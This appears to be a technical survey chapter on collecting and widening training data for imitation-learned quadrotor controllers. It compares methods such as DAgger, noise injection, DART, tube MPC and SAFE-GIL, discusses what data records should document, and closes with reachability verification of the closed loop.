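Ross and colleagues collected training data by flying a drone 1 km through a park with about one tree per 12 × 12 m, and 1.2 km through a forest with about one tree per 3 × 3 m. That is roughly 17 minutes of flight in the park at 1 m/s and 13 minutes in the forest at 1.5 m/s. A light tether restrained the drone throughout.

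The pilot steered around trees early, so most of the demonstrations showed straight flight with trees off to the side. They contained no hard turns in front of a nearby trunk, which is what the learned controller needed once it had made a mistake. In later rounds, the learned controller therefore flew while the pilot only indicated the right command, as DAgger requires. This made the labels harder to get right:

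- Without seeing the effect of a command, the pilot tended to turn too hard. The researchers added a line to the video that showed roughly where the command would lead.
- The pilot reacted late to a drone that someone else was in effect flying. The researchers replayed the video at a third of its speed and recorded the commands then.
- The pilot could take over or force a landing to prevent a crash. This protected the drone but removed the last moments before a collision from the data.

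The pilot also hit obstacles, flying about 80 m per failure in the forest if branches and leaves count, while the final learned controller flew about 40 m. If failures come at a constant rate, a perfect copy of this pilot would have only a 29 percent chance of flying 100 m without a failure. Ross and colleagues attribute the trouble with branches partly to the pilot's inability to tell them from the background. In the park, 29 percent of the learned controller's failures involved obstacles outside the camera's narrow view, and better labels alone could not have prevented these.

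In a simulator, a person can demonstrate a flight without risking a drone. In *Gaze-Informed Multi-Objective Imitation Learning from Human Demonstrations*, Bera, Goecks and colleagues (2021) used a simulated AR.Drone in a photorealistic forest. The demonstrator had to find a yellow truck and fly to within 5 m of it, using a game controller and seeing only the drone's forward view on a monitor. An eye tracker recorded where the demonstrator looked. The data also include depth images and inertial readings, which the learned controller received but the demonstrator did not.

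Bera and colleagues chose start and truck positions from 25 possible locations, which give 600 ordered pairs. They used 200 of these pairs, each with a random initial heading, and recorded one successful run for each. They trained on 180 runs and tested on the other 20 pairs. Plain behaviour cloning completed 16.8 percent of test rollouts, and a version that also learned to predict the demonstrator's gaze completed 30.5 percent. Both had collision rates just above 50 percent.

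Bera and colleagues mainly blame the small amount of data, but its composition probably mattered too. Every demonstration reached the truck, and the turning commands were so often close to zero that the researchers had to oversample the turns. The test was also easier than it looks, because the test pairs combined familiar places in new ways. On average, each location served as a start in about seven of the training runs.

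### Computed experts that know the true state

A privileged expert is a program that uses information the learned controller will not have, such as the vehicle's exact position and velocity. It can label any number of states and always applies the same rule.

Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Drone Racing*, taught a quadrotor to fly through gates using an expert program that knew the position of every gate. The program first computed a smooth path through all the gates. For any position of the drone, it then found the nearest point on the path and projected a point a certain distance further along into the camera image. The label consisted of that image point and the path's speed. The network predicted both from a single image of 300 × 200 pixels, and a conventional planner and controller used the predictions to fly the drone. For the simulated experiments, the researchers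 collected 20,000 images with fixed gates and 100,000 with gates in random positions.

In *Deep Drone Acrobatics*, Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues (2020) trained a network to fly loops and rolls, with accelerations of up to three times gravity, by commanding thrust and body rates directly. Their expert was a model predictive controller that followed a planned manoeuvre using the simulator's true state. All the training data came from 150 simulated rollouts, flown with a mixture of expert, learned and random commands. The researchers varied the sensor biases and the thrust-to-weight ratio by up to 10 percent so that the network would not depend on the exact properties of one vehicle.

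This network received inertial readings, the planned manoeuvre and, instead of raw camera images, the movements of 40 distinctive points that conventional software tracked from image to image. These movements were used because they look much the same in a simulator and in reality. A comparison network that received raw images succeeded in 80 percent of runs in its training scene but in none with unfamiliar backgrounds. The network with tracked points succeeded in every run in all three scenes. On a real quadrotor, without further training, it completed all ten attempts at each of three manoeuvres.

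Privileged experts introduce an error that human pilots with the same view as the robot largely avoid. Suppose several states s produce the same observation o. A network trained to minimise squared error can do no better than the average of the expert's commands over those states,

π(o) = E[π*(s) | o].

If the expert turns left (−1) in half of the cases with the same observation and right (+1) in the other half, the controller that best fits the demonstrations averages the two commands to 0 and flies straight on. More data of the same kind won't help, because the observation doesn't contain the information needed to choose a direction.

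When no gate is in view, a racing drone needs another cue to decide where to turn. In an extended version of *Deep Drone Racing*, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019) explain that a network trained on images of the real track can use landmarks in the background. A network trained on simulated tracks with random backgrounds cannot, so it has to rely on a fixed rule, such as turning right whenever it sees no gate. They expect such a network to fail on a figure-eight track.

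A privileged expert can also be wrong. The racing expert plans for fixed gates. In simulation, a drone that followed the precomputed path failed after small gate movements, while the learned controller, trained on many different layouts, coped with movements of up to 1.5 times the size of a gate. When gates can move, a bound on the distance from the expert's path would therefore not be evidence of safety.

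### Recording without flying

The label in the racing work depends on the camera's position and orientation but not on how the camera got there, so Kaufmann and colleagues could collect real images without flying. They carried the quadrotor through the track by hand while the expert labelled the images, because they considered it too risky to let a partly trained network control a real drone. They collected 25,000 images of the track with fixed gates, 15,000 more with other gate positions, and 23,000 for experiments with a narrow gap.

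A person can hold the drone well off the path or right beside a gate, where flying it would probably end in a crash. But the labels are only as accurate as the drone's estimate of its own position, and that estimate drifted, so the researchers recorded a small part of the track at a time, restarting from a known position each time.

A drone carried by hand does not move as it does in flight. The planned racing path allowed a thrust per unit of mass of up to 18 m/s², almost twice gravity. At that thrust, a quadrotor holding its height tilts by 57 degrees, along with any camera fixed to its body. A carried drone records such views only if the person tilts it. Carrying is also no use for labels that depend on speed, such as the acrobatics expert's thrust and body-rate commands. The expert's manoeuvres begin at 4.5 m/s.

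Simulated images can train a controller as well as real ones, or better. Loquercio and colleagues compared a controller trained on real images, recorded while carrying the robot by hand, with one trained in a visibly artificial simulator with randomised lighting, textures and gate shapes. On the real track, the two did about equally well with four lamps and with two, the lighting conditions covered by the real recordings. With a single lamp, the simulator-trained controller did better.

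Handheld recording was still in use in July 2026, when Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AEROACT*, presented a 1.3-billion-parameter network that flies a quadrotor from instructions in ordinary language. They write that collecting real quadrotor demonstrations on a large scale remains expensive and risky. They built a handheld rig from a wide-angle (fisheye) camera, a stereo camera that estimates the rig's motion, and a small computer. Software converts the measured motion into the poses a simulated quadrotor would have, then crops each wide image to what a camera on that quadrotor would see. This supplies the tilt that handheld recordings lack, to the extent that the simulated quadrotor tilts like a real one.

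The network predicts two-second path segments, each defined by its displacement and its final velocity and acceleration. Segments are relative to the current position, so slow drift in the position estimate should be less harmful than in the 2018 recordings, where the label depended on the gates' positions on a map.

The rig produced 858 trajectories averaging 13 seconds each, for a total of 332,429 frames, or about three hours. Most of the training data came from simulation, which supplied 900,000 clips with 320 million frames, almost a thousand for every real frame. In the simulated tracking task, for example, an expert controller kept the quadrotor close to a target moving through random corridors.

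The handheld data cannot include examples of a drone failing to follow its commands, and they contain no gusts, motor vibration or crashes. There is also little evidence that they help. In simulation, the network did about as well after training on them as before, though at the slowest update rate it failed in one of 20 tracking episodes, up from none. The real flights were short and indoors, and Zhang and colleagues report no comparison of real flights with and without the handheld data.

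### Images from cars, bicycles and crashes

PULP-Dronet was trained on images taken from cars and bicycles that had already been used to train its predecessor, DroNet, which was meant for city streets. *A Survey of Offline and Online Learning-Based Algorithms for Multirotor UAVs* (2024) explains that collecting data there with a drone endangers people and traffic, even if an expert flies it. DroNet's researchers instead collected the collision images with a camera on a bicycle's handlebars. According to *Autonomous Navigation in Dynamic Environments* (2021), DroNet's original training used no drone images.

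The number of images overstates the amount of independent evidence. According to *Forecasting Time-to-Collision from Monocular Video* (2019), the bicycle data consist of about 137 sequences that start far from an obstacle and stop very close to it. The 32,200 images therefore average about 235 per sequence, and most are nearly identical to their neighbours. Published counts of the car images also differ, with over 70,000 in the 2024 survey and 39,100 in the later work on nano-drones. The survey's figure probably includes the bicycle images, since the two sets total 71,300.

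A car cannot turn on the spot as a quadrotor can, and the cyclist always stopped in time. *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* also describes 1,300 images from the nano-drone's own camera. These make up less than 2 percent of the total and have only collision labels.

Recordings of good driving, like those of good piloting, rarely show the vehicle off course. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) reports that a car trained only on a human driver's recordings slowly drifts off the road. The data-collection car had three cameras behind the windscreen, and the training set included extra images of the car shifted sideways in its lane or turned away from the road's direction. A hiker carrying several cameras has collected similar images on forest trails.

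Expert demonstrations almost never include crashes, so Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) deliberately collected them in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*. They flew an AR.Drone 2.0 with a cheap protective hull in 20 indoor environments. The drone took off, picked a random direction and flew straight until it hit something. It then returned to its starting point, using an extra camera to locate itself, and picked another direction. In 40 hours of flying it collided 11,500 times. In a second stage, a controller trained on these crashes flew the drone, which added collisions that straight-line flight would not have produced.

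The researchers labelled the drone's images automatically, using a jolt in the accelerometer readings to detect the moment of impact. They labelled a fixed number of images from the start of each flight "keep going", gave a fixed number from the end the opposite label, and discarded the rest. The trained network predicts whether the drone should fly straight ahead. To steer, the drone runs the network on the left part, the whole and the right part of the current image, and turns towards the side with the better score.

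These labels take little effort to produce and involve no human judgement, but they are coarse. A flight that starts close to a wall still gets "keep going" labels at its start. The images discarded from the middle of each flight cover the distances at which a drone should begin to turn, so the network has to interpolate there. The crash flights contain no recoveries, since each one ends in a collision.

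Gandhi and colleagues tested the controller in six indoor spaces, two of them from the training set, with five runs in each. In a bare hallway it flew 115 m on average before a collision, compared with 96 m for people who saw only the camera image. In a corridor with a glass door, it flew 28 m and the people flew 84 m.

### Photorealistic reconstructions

A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network that is fitted to photographs of a place and can then render it from new viewpoints. A privileged expert can then fly through a simulated copy of a real room. *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Visual Quadrotor Control with Hard Constraints* (Miao, Shen and Mitra, 2025) presents FalconGym, a NeRF simulator of three race tracks in a 6 × 6 m room.

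A person walked around each track with a camera for about five minutes and took between 839 and 1,583 pictures, while a motion-capture system measured the camera's position to a fraction of a millimetre. Fitting the NeRF took about 15 minutes. An expert with access to the exact positions of the drone and the next gate flew through the rendered tracks at 1 m/s by commanding accelerations, with mild random noise to spread out the states. The learned controller received a rendered image, inertial readings, the next gate's position and an estimate of the drone's own position.

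The position estimate comes from another network and is typically off by 20 to 35 cm, which is large for gates with a radius of 38 cm. Miao and colleagues measured the estimator's errors in about 500 simulated runs. For each true position, they then created 50 false estimates using errors drawn from the middle 80 percent of those measured, and labelled all 50 with the same expert command. The final set has about 500,000 examples but only about 10,000 different true positions. It also leaves out the largest errors, which probably matter most for safety.

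On the real drone, the controller passed 115 of 120 gates in 30 flights. All five failures happened at the second gate of the same track. Miao and colleagues found small rendering faults in the reconstruction of that track. When they replaced the real photograph with an image containing these faults and kept everything else the same, the controller's commands changed markedly. The faults would have been hard to detect from average image quality, because the usual pixel-by-pixel score was almost the same for all three tracks and a measure of perceived similarity was only slightly worse for this one.

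FalconGym's images are much more complex than its model of motion, in which the drone accelerates as commanded. Flying the expert both in simulation and in reality is one way to measure what this model leaves out. The expert's average distance from the centre of the gates was 2.5 to 5.1 cm in simulation and 6.2 to 9.8 cm in reality. The expert used exact positions and no images, so the increase probably comes from the model of motion.

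### How the methods compare

| Method | Risk to the drone | Fidelity | Recovery and failure | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot on a real drone | High | Real images and motion | Few recoveries; takeovers cut failures short | Late, sometimes exaggerated |
| Pilot in a simulator | None | Rendered images, modelled motion | Few, especially if only successes remain | Human commands, with human delay |
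| Privileged expert in a simulator | None | As good as the simulator | As many as the designer arranges | Consistent, but may depend on facts the robot cannot see |
| Hand-carried camera | Low | Real images, no real flight | Off-path positions, but not at flying speed | As accurate as the position estimate |
| Cars and bicycles | None | Real images from another vehicle | Close approaches, no crashes | Made for a different vehicle |
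| Deliberate crashes | Accepted in advance | Real images and motion | Thousands of crashes, few recoveries | Automatic but coarse |
| Reconstructed scenes | None | Near-photographic, with local faults | As many as the designer arranges | Consistent, as with other privileged experts |

The two most recent flight systems here, FalconGym and AeroAct, combine several of these methods. A person walks around with a camera for minutes or hours, and a computed expert then produces hundreds of thousands or millions of examples in simulation. AeroAct also renders part of its simulated data from reconstructed scenes, using a faster technique called Gaussian splatting. This combination is sensible because the real recordings capture how the world looks and the expert provides consistent commands at no risk.

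Neither training set contains data from a real quadrotor responding to its commands. This is the most serious omission for safety analysis, because the closed loop consists of the controller and the dynamics f. A claim about a controller trained this way needs separate flight data to show how closely the real vehicle behaves like the simulated one.

### What a data record should contain

An analyst who has only a folder of images and commands cannot tell how they were produced. Some of the missing facts can completely change a safety claim, so the people who collect the data have to record them.

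The record should include the rule for choosing starting conditions, in enough detail that someone else could use it to generate new ones. Bera and colleagues' use of 25 locations with random headings is specific enough, but "slightly varied initial poses" is too vague. The record should also include the number of independent runs as well as frames, and identify which runs come from the same place or source.

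Test error can be lower when training and test clips share a source, as *FPV-CRASH* shows. Zhang, Wang and colleagues published this set of 1,052 drone videos in October 2026. Half of the videos contain a crash, and the task is to find the moment of impact. The clips come from about 40 online compilations of crashes and three of normal flights. The average error was 0.56 seconds with a random split into training and test clips, and 0.72 seconds when the researchers kept whole compilations out of training. They also searched all pairs of clips for near-duplicates and found 13, because compilations often reuse footage.

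The record should also include the expert's own failure rate, measured under the conditions of the claim and with the same definition of failure. The definition can change the rate greatly. The forest pilot flew about 500 m with one failure if only tree trunks count, but only about 80 m per failure if branches and leaves count too. For a computed expert, the record should state what privileged information the expert used and how it performs on the real vehicle, as Miao and colleagues did. If people provide the labels, a second person should label a sample independently. In *FPV-CRASH*, a second annotator relabelled 53 crash clips and agreed with the first to within half a second on 85.7 percent of them. No whole number of clips out of 53 gives that percentage (36 out of 42 would), so the record should include counts.

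A safety analysis needs separate figures for the delay during recording and the delay in use. If a pilot flying at 1.5 m/s reacts 0.3 seconds late, each command suits a position 45 cm back, and a network trained on images paired with the commands given at the same instant learns that error. In use, the delay depends on the hardware. FalconGym took about 39 milliseconds from sending the sensor data to receiving a command, during which a drone at 1 m/s moves 4 cm. AeroAct's network took about 0.8 seconds in real flight, during which a drone at the same speed moves 80 cm.

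Finally, the record should list which runs the researchers discarded and why. *FPV-CRASH* excludes blackouts and uncontrolled descents without visible contact, and warns that it may therefore under-represent impacts in poor light or out of view. Discarding demonstrations can hide the expert's failures altogether. Suppose a pilot attempts 220 runs, crashes in 20 of them, and hands over the 200 successes. Someone who thinks these were all the attempts would calculate, with 95 percent confidence, that the pilot fails in at most 1.5 percent of runs, when the pilot actually crashed in 9 percent.

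## Widening the data around the expert's path

Ordinary demonstrations contain few recoveries, and the lower bounds on drift rule out a general fix through training alone. The data must therefore also cover states off the expert's path, paired with the expert's commands there. These states can come from the learned controller's own mistakes, random noise, a calculation of where disturbances could carry the robot, or a deliberate push towards danger.

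### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds:

1. Record the expert and train a first network on the recordings.
2. Let the network control the robot, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right command in each of those states.
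4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data, train a new network on everything, and return to step 2.
5. After the last round, keep whichever network does best in validation.

Behaviour cloning has the H²p bound described earlier, where p is the chance of a wrong action at each step of the expert's path and H is the number of steps. DAgger's guarantee is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uHε + a constant,

where J is the expected total cost of a run. The error ε is the lowest average error that any single controller of the chosen type could achieve on the states from all rounds. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With 100 steps, an error of 0.001 and u = 5, the main term is 0.5, compared with 10 for behaviour cloning.

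The important quantity for safety is u, which is small if the expert can recover from any single mistake. But when the robot is half a metre from a tree, one wrong command may make a crash unavoidable. In the worst case, u is proportional to H, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

A cloned flight controller also fails to meet some of the theorem's conditions. The training loss has to be strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single minimum), but a neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights. The bound on cost also counts any command that differs from the expert's as a full mistake, so, like the bound for cloning, it suits discrete actions better than continuous commands. A weaker result allows continuous commands but still requires convexity. Under this result, at least one of the networks has an average loss, on the states it visits itself, of at most ε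 plus a term that shrinks as 1/H. Held-out demonstrations cannot measure this loss, but even a small average loss doesn't guarantee a minimum distance from the nearest wall.

On hardware, the dangerous step is step 2, in which a half-trained network flies the robot. Kaufmann and colleagues limited this danger for their racing drone by letting the expert take over. They first trained the network on 40 seconds of expert flight. The network then flew for 40 seconds, but its commands took effect only if they kept the drone within 0.5 m of the planned path. Otherwise the expert's command replaced them and became a new training example. Once the network could complete the track with fewer than 50 expert commands, the researchers widened the margin by 0.5 m. They repeated this until the network no longer needed the expert's help.

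The dimensions suggest why they considered this too risky for the real drone. The simulated gates measured 1.3 m, and the path ran through their centres. At the first margin, the drone's centre could pass 15 cm from the frame, and at the next, the drone could hit it.

### Adding noise to the expert's commands

In the paper with their chunking theorem, Zhang and colleagues also prove that the data can be collected without the learned controller. At each step the expert gives a command π*(x), and the robot executes π*(x) + σz, where z is a random vector of length at most 1 and σ sets the noise level. The training data contain the clean command π*(x), not the noisy one. Some demonstrations, half of them in the theorem, are recorded without noise. Ordinary behaviour cloning then fits a network to the whole set.

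The theorem assumes that the dynamics, the expert and the learned controller are all smooth, and that the robot is incrementally stable under the expert. It does not require stability without feedback, so unlike the chunking theorem it could apply to a quadrotor with no inner loop. If σ is below a limit that depends on the smoothness, then

trajectory error ≤ constant × (H/σ²) × command error on the recorded states,

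where both errors are squared and summed over a run of H steps. The bound grows in proportion to the horizon, not exponentially, and more noise tightens it until σ reaches the limit. As with slope matching, an MPC expert may not be smooth enough.

Noise works because it enters the loop in the same place as the learned controller's mistakes. Near the expert's path, the deviation δ approximately follows

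δ(t+1) = (A + BK)δ(t) + Be(t).

A and B are the slopes of the dynamics with respect to the state and the command, K is the slope of the expert's command, and e(t) is whatever gets added to that command. During collection e(t) is the noise, and in use it is the learned controller's error. If A, B and K are constant, and M stands for A + BK, the noise spreads the states with a covariance proportional to σ²W, where

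W = BBᵀ + M BBᵀ Mᵀ + M² BBᵀ (M²)ᵀ + …

The eigenvectors of W with large eigenvalues are the directions in which command errors build up most. Noise spreads the states furthest in those same directions, so they get the most informative data. Other directions get little, but command errors hardly reach them either. (Curvature does leak some error into them, in proportion to the square of the deviation.)

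In the line-following example, copies A and B both had an error of 0.02 on clean demonstrations. Adding noise of up to 0.5 m either way to each of the expert's commands spreads the robot's position around the line with a standard deviation of about 0.66 m. Copy A's root-mean-square error on these states is still 0.02, but copy B's is 0.10, so training would reject copy B. With noise of up to 0.1 m, copy B's error would be only 0.028, and the two copies would be much harder to tell apart.

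The clean runs are included because noise that averages zero can still shift the average path. For example, a quadrotor loses lift whichever way it tilts, so random tilting tends to make it fly lower. A network trained only on such flights has little data on the path the expert follows in calm air, and fitting the noisy flights more closely does not remove the resulting error. Zhang and colleagues prove that this shift can be unavoidable, using two experts that could be distinguished with a single clean run. Their result holds with probability at least 1 − n·exp(−√d) for n noisy runs and d commands. With a quadrotor's four commands, this lower bound falls to zero by eight runs, so the result matters mostly for robots with many more motors.

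### DART

*DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) fits the noise to the learned controller's errors. It collects a first batch of demonstrations, trains a network on them, and measures how the network's commands differ from the expert's on held-out runs. In the next batch, it adds Gaussian noise to the expert's commands, with the same covariance as these differences but scaled to the error expected of the final network. If the network tends to get roll wrong but not thrust, the noise mostly disturbs roll.

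Under their bound, the total loss on noisy demonstrations and the total loss in use differ by at most H√(D/2). Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probability distribution of the learned controller's runs differs from that of the noisy expert's. Because the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1, the difference over H steps can never exceed H anyway, so the bound is informative only if D is below 2, which the method does not ensure.

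The experiments are more persuasive. DART matched DAgger's final performance on four simulated walking and running robots. On Humanoid, the most complex of these, the noise reduced the expert's reward during data collection by only 5 percent, whereas the half-trained controllers that DAgger ran received over 80 percent less reward than the expert.

Laskey and colleagues also tested DART on a real Toyota robot that had to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. Four people each gave 10 clean demonstrations and then 30 more with each method. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 49 percent of trials and DART in 79 percent. DART's success rate fell to 72 percent when the noise scale was doubled, possibly because people found the stronger disturbances hard to correct. The theory assumes that noise doesn't affect the expert's own commands, which is more plausible when the expert is a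 program than when it is a person with a joystick.

Noise may not have to be fitted to the learner. In simulation, Zhang and colleagues compared DAgger and DART with adding equal random noise to all commands. This noise did about as well as both methods on HalfCheetah, once it was large enough, and was more reliable than either on Humanoid. They suggest that DAgger suffered from poor early runs and DART from shaping the noise too aggressively.

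Laskey and colleagues had found that equal noise on every command performed badly. The most likely reason for the disagreement is the size of the noise. Theirs had a standard deviation of 1, while the noise that Zhang and colleagues call sizable on HalfCheetah shifts each command by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. At that level, a network trained on the clean commands improved, but training on the noisy ones was catastrophic. Zhang and colleagues also mixed in clean runs, but on HalfCheetah their share made little difference once there were enough noisy runs.

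### Calculating the off-course data

If the expert is a model predictive controller, a program can calculate its off-course commands without disturbing the robot at all. Tagliabue, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration-Efficient Guided Policy Search via Imitation of Robust Tube MPC*, do this for a quadrotor. The designer first chooses a set of possible disturbances, here forces of up to 30 percent of the drone's weight. The robust MPC then plans states x̄ and commands ū for calm air, and a simple feedback rule corrects any deviation:

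u = ū + K(x − x̄).

For a linear model, this rule keeps the drone inside a fixed region around the plan, called a tube, under every disturbance in the chosen set. The planner leaves enough margin for the whole tube to satisfy the limits on position, speed and tilt. In the line-following example, disturbances of up to 0.02 m a step give a tube that extends 0.2 m on either side.

The tube contains the states the drone might visit in wind, and the feedback rule gives a command for each of them without solving another optimisation. One calm demonstration can therefore supply many extra training pairs. Tagliabue and colleagues draw a box around the tube at each step and take the centre of every face, which gives 16 extra pairs for a state with eight variables. A seven-second demonstration at ten steps a second yields about 1,100 extra pairs.

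They tested the result on a simulated seven-second figure of eight, with wind-like forces of 25 to 30 percent of the drone's weight. A run counted as a success if the drone never violated a limit:

| Training method | Demonstrations before first full success | Final success in wind |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Never reached | Below 1% |
| DAgger | 7 | 98% |
| Cloning, with random disturbances in training | 14 | 95% |
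| DAgger, with random disturbances in training | 10 | 100% |
| Cloning, with tube data | 1 | 100% |

Using the box's 256 corners instead of its 16 face centres gave the same success rate, but the cloned commands differed from the expert's by 26 percent instead of 4 percent. The network had only two layers of 32 units and may have been too small for the extra data.

A network trained on one simulated demonstration without wind flew a real quadrotor. The quadrotor hovered in front of a leaf blower and flew a figure of eight past three leaf blowers at up to 3 m/s. The wind pushed it well off position but did not destabilise it. Tagliabue and colleagues give no success rate for these flights.

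In *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC*, Tagliabue and How (2023) extend the method to nonlinear models, which a flip requires. The feedback rule for these models is a slow optimisation, so they replace it with a linear approximation around the plan and tighten the constraints to allow for the approximation's error. They trained a network with two demonstrations in less than 100 seconds, and it flew a real quadrotor through a full flip, with the rotation taking about half a second. The acrobatics network described earlier needed 150 rollouts, but the flip network learned from a much easier input, an estimate of the full state.

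The tube's guarantee covers the robust MPC but not the network that copies it. It would also cover the network if the disturbance set allowed for the network's command errors and someone proved that those errors stay within that allowance everywhere in the tube. Tagliabue and colleagues include such errors in the disturbance set in principle, but training on selected points does not bound the errors between those points. They also estimated the tube from randomly sampled disturbances, so the true tube may be larger.

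### Pushing the expert towards danger

A drone can be safe far from its path in open air, yet about to hit a wall after drifting only slightly. Random noise doesn't take this difference into account. In *SAFE-GIL*, Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024) instead use disturbances that push the robot towards danger, so that the expert has to demonstrate how to escape.

They begin with a value V(x) for every state, which measures how close the robot would come to failure from x if it steered as well as possible against the worst disturbance. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for computing such worst cases, obtains V from a model of the robot and a definition of failure. At each step of a demonstration, the procedure is:

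1. Draw a limit on the disturbance at random, between zero and a fixed maximum.
2. Find the disturbance within that limit that lowers V fastest.
3. Add it to the expert's command and execute the sum.
4. Record the expert's clean command.

Ciftci and colleagues tried this on a simulated wheeled robot among obstacles and on a simulated aircraft that taxis using a camera. They varied the maximum disturbance, given here as a share of the strongest steering command:

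| Task | Maximum disturbance | Failed runs | Average cost of safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 0.2 | 19% | 2,975 |
| Wheeled robot | 0.4 | 11% | 3,089 |
| Wheeled robot | 0.6 | 7% | 3,156 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 0.1 | 66% | 9.5 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 0.3 | 63% | 12.6 |
| Taxiing aircraft | 0.5 | 11% | 14.1 |

Stronger disturbances made the learned controllers safer but worse at the task. The cost rose by 6 percent for the wheeled robot and by 48 percent for the aircraft. The aircraft's cost is its mean squared distance from the runway's centreline. Its increase may be partly an artefact, because the average leaves out failed runs. When two thirds of the runs fail, the remaining third probably had the easiest starts.

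Gaussian noise, uniform noise and DART did not make the wheeled robot any safer. Zhang and colleagues' theorem is consistent with this result, because it bounds the distance from the expert's path, not from obstacles. Adding SAFE-GIL's disturbances to DAgger's expert runs gave fewer collisions than DAgger alone and better task performance than SAFE-GIL alone.

For the hardware test, a person used a gamepad to fly a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, past cylindrical obstacles in two layouts. Each controller learned from these demonstrations then made five flights in each of those layouts and in each of two new ones. The cloned controller collided in 11 of its 20 flights and the SAFE-GIL controller in none. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but zero collisions in 20 flights is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14 percent (at 95 percent confidence), and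 zero in five flights in a single layout with a rate of up to 45 percent. The model behind V was also crude, since it assumed that the drone could change its tilt instantly. A model can evidently help choose useful disturbances even when it is too inaccurate to support a proof.

If the disturbances are too large, the expert can no longer recover and the demonstrations end in collisions. Ciftci and colleagues found the best balance between safety and performance at disturbance levels of 20 to 30 percent of the control range.

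### Choosing a method

| Method | Model of the robot | What the expert must do | Risk during collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Not needed | Label any state the learned controller reaches | High on hardware, since half-trained networks fly |
| Noise injection, including DART | Not needed | Fly while noise disturbs the commands | Depends on the noise level |
| Tube data | Needed, with limits on the disturbances | Be a robust MPC whose plan and feedback rule are available | Low, since one calm run may be enough |
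| SAFE-GIL | Approximate model needed, with a definition of failure | Fly while something pushes the robot towards obstacles | Close approaches by design |

For a quadrotor with a computed expert and a reliable state estimate, tube data are the obvious first choice, because a good model is available and the method needs few flights. But the extra states come without camera images, so training a controller that flies by camera would also require a way to render them. With a human pilot, noise injection is the simplest option. DAgger is best used only in simulation, where crashes do no damage and a program can label every state. SAFE-GIL makes most sense when the expert's normal route passes close to obstacles.

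### How missing coverage appears in tests

Tests run only in the demonstration conditions can completely miss a lack of coverage. In Tagliabue and colleagues' calm simulations, behaviour cloning eventually succeeded in every run, but it almost always failed in wind. The tests therefore have to include the disturbances named in the safety claim, at full strength.

Another sign of missing recovery data is that more demonstrations of the same kind bring little improvement. The cloned wheeled robot's collision rate fell only slowly as Ciftci and colleagues added ordinary demonstrations, because the expert never visited some of the dangerous states. It is also a sign when a robot survives a disturbance but doesn't return to its path. On the simulated runway, an override given the aircraft's exact position kept the aircraft on the tarmac, but the cloned controller never steered it back to the centreline.

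If the expert can label any state, missing coverage can be measured directly. Laskey and colleagues compared each learned controller's command error on the expert's states with its error on the states it reached by itself. The difference was smaller with DAgger and DART than with behaviour cloning. In the line-following example, copy A's error would stay the same, but copy B's would rise to 0.65 after 50 steps on its own.

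Some gaps are visible in the data before any test flight. Ciftci and colleagues plotted the values of V in their taxiing data and found that SAFE-GIL's demonstrations contained more low values, which mark states close to failure. If a safety claim covers starting conditions or gusts that would take a drone to lower values of V than any in its training data, those are good conditions to test first.

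## Proving what the closed loop can reach

A test flight checks one starting state at a time. Reachability analysis moves a whole set of states through the closed loop at once. It works as follows:

1. Start with a set that contains every state the robot can be in now.
2. Bound the commands that the network can give anywhere in that set.
3. Push the states and commands through the dynamics, and enclose the results in a new set that certainly contains every possible next state.
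4. Check the new set against the specification, then return to step 2 with it, until the end of the horizon.

Each enclosure over-approximates the reachable set, so if no enclosure touches a failure state, no run can fail. If one does, the result is inconclusive because safe and unsafe systems can both produce it, as Xie and Alanwar (2026) stress in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*.

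### A network with two neurons

Take a robot with a single state variable x, the dynamics x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5u(t), and the controller

u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

ReLU(z), a common building block of neural networks, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the robot starts with x anywhere between −1 and 1, and fails if x reaches 1.2 or −1.2.

This example is easy to solve by hand. The two terms always add up to −x, so each step halves x, and the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A network with hundreds of neurons rarely simplifies like this, so verification tools bound the neurons one at a time and combine the bounds.

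The simplest bounds are intervals. Each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, so u lies between −1 and 1, and x + 0.5u lies between −1.5 and 1.5. These bounds are inconclusive because 1.5 is beyond the failure limit. But x + 0.5u can reach 1.5 only if x = 1 and u = 1 together, and the controller commands u = 1 only when x = −1.

The intervals do not preserve the correlation between the state and the command. This is particularly damaging for feedback, which works by pushing against a deviation, because interval analysis must also allow for a command that pushes the same way as the deviation. Each further step multiplies the bound by 1.5, so after ten steps it is ±58, while the true state is within 0.001 of zero.

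### Linear bounds

CROWN is a method that preserves much of this correlation by bounding each neuron between two straight lines. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how it works. If the input z of a ReLU can be negative or positive, the upper line joins the two ends of its graph. The lower line passes through the origin with any slope α between 0 and 1. For z between −1 and 1, with α = 0.5, this gives

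0.5z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.5z + 0.5.

The next state is x − 0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x). To bound it from above, use the lower line for the neuron with the minus sign and the upper line for the other:

x(t+1) ≤ x − 0.25x + (−0.25x + 0.25) = 0.5x + 0.25.

In the same way, x(t+1) is at least 0.5x − 0.25. Substituting the range of x only at this point gives −0.75 to 0.75 for x(t+1), which proves that the next state is safe. It also proves safety for all time, because this new set lies inside the set of starting states, so the same argument applies at every later step.

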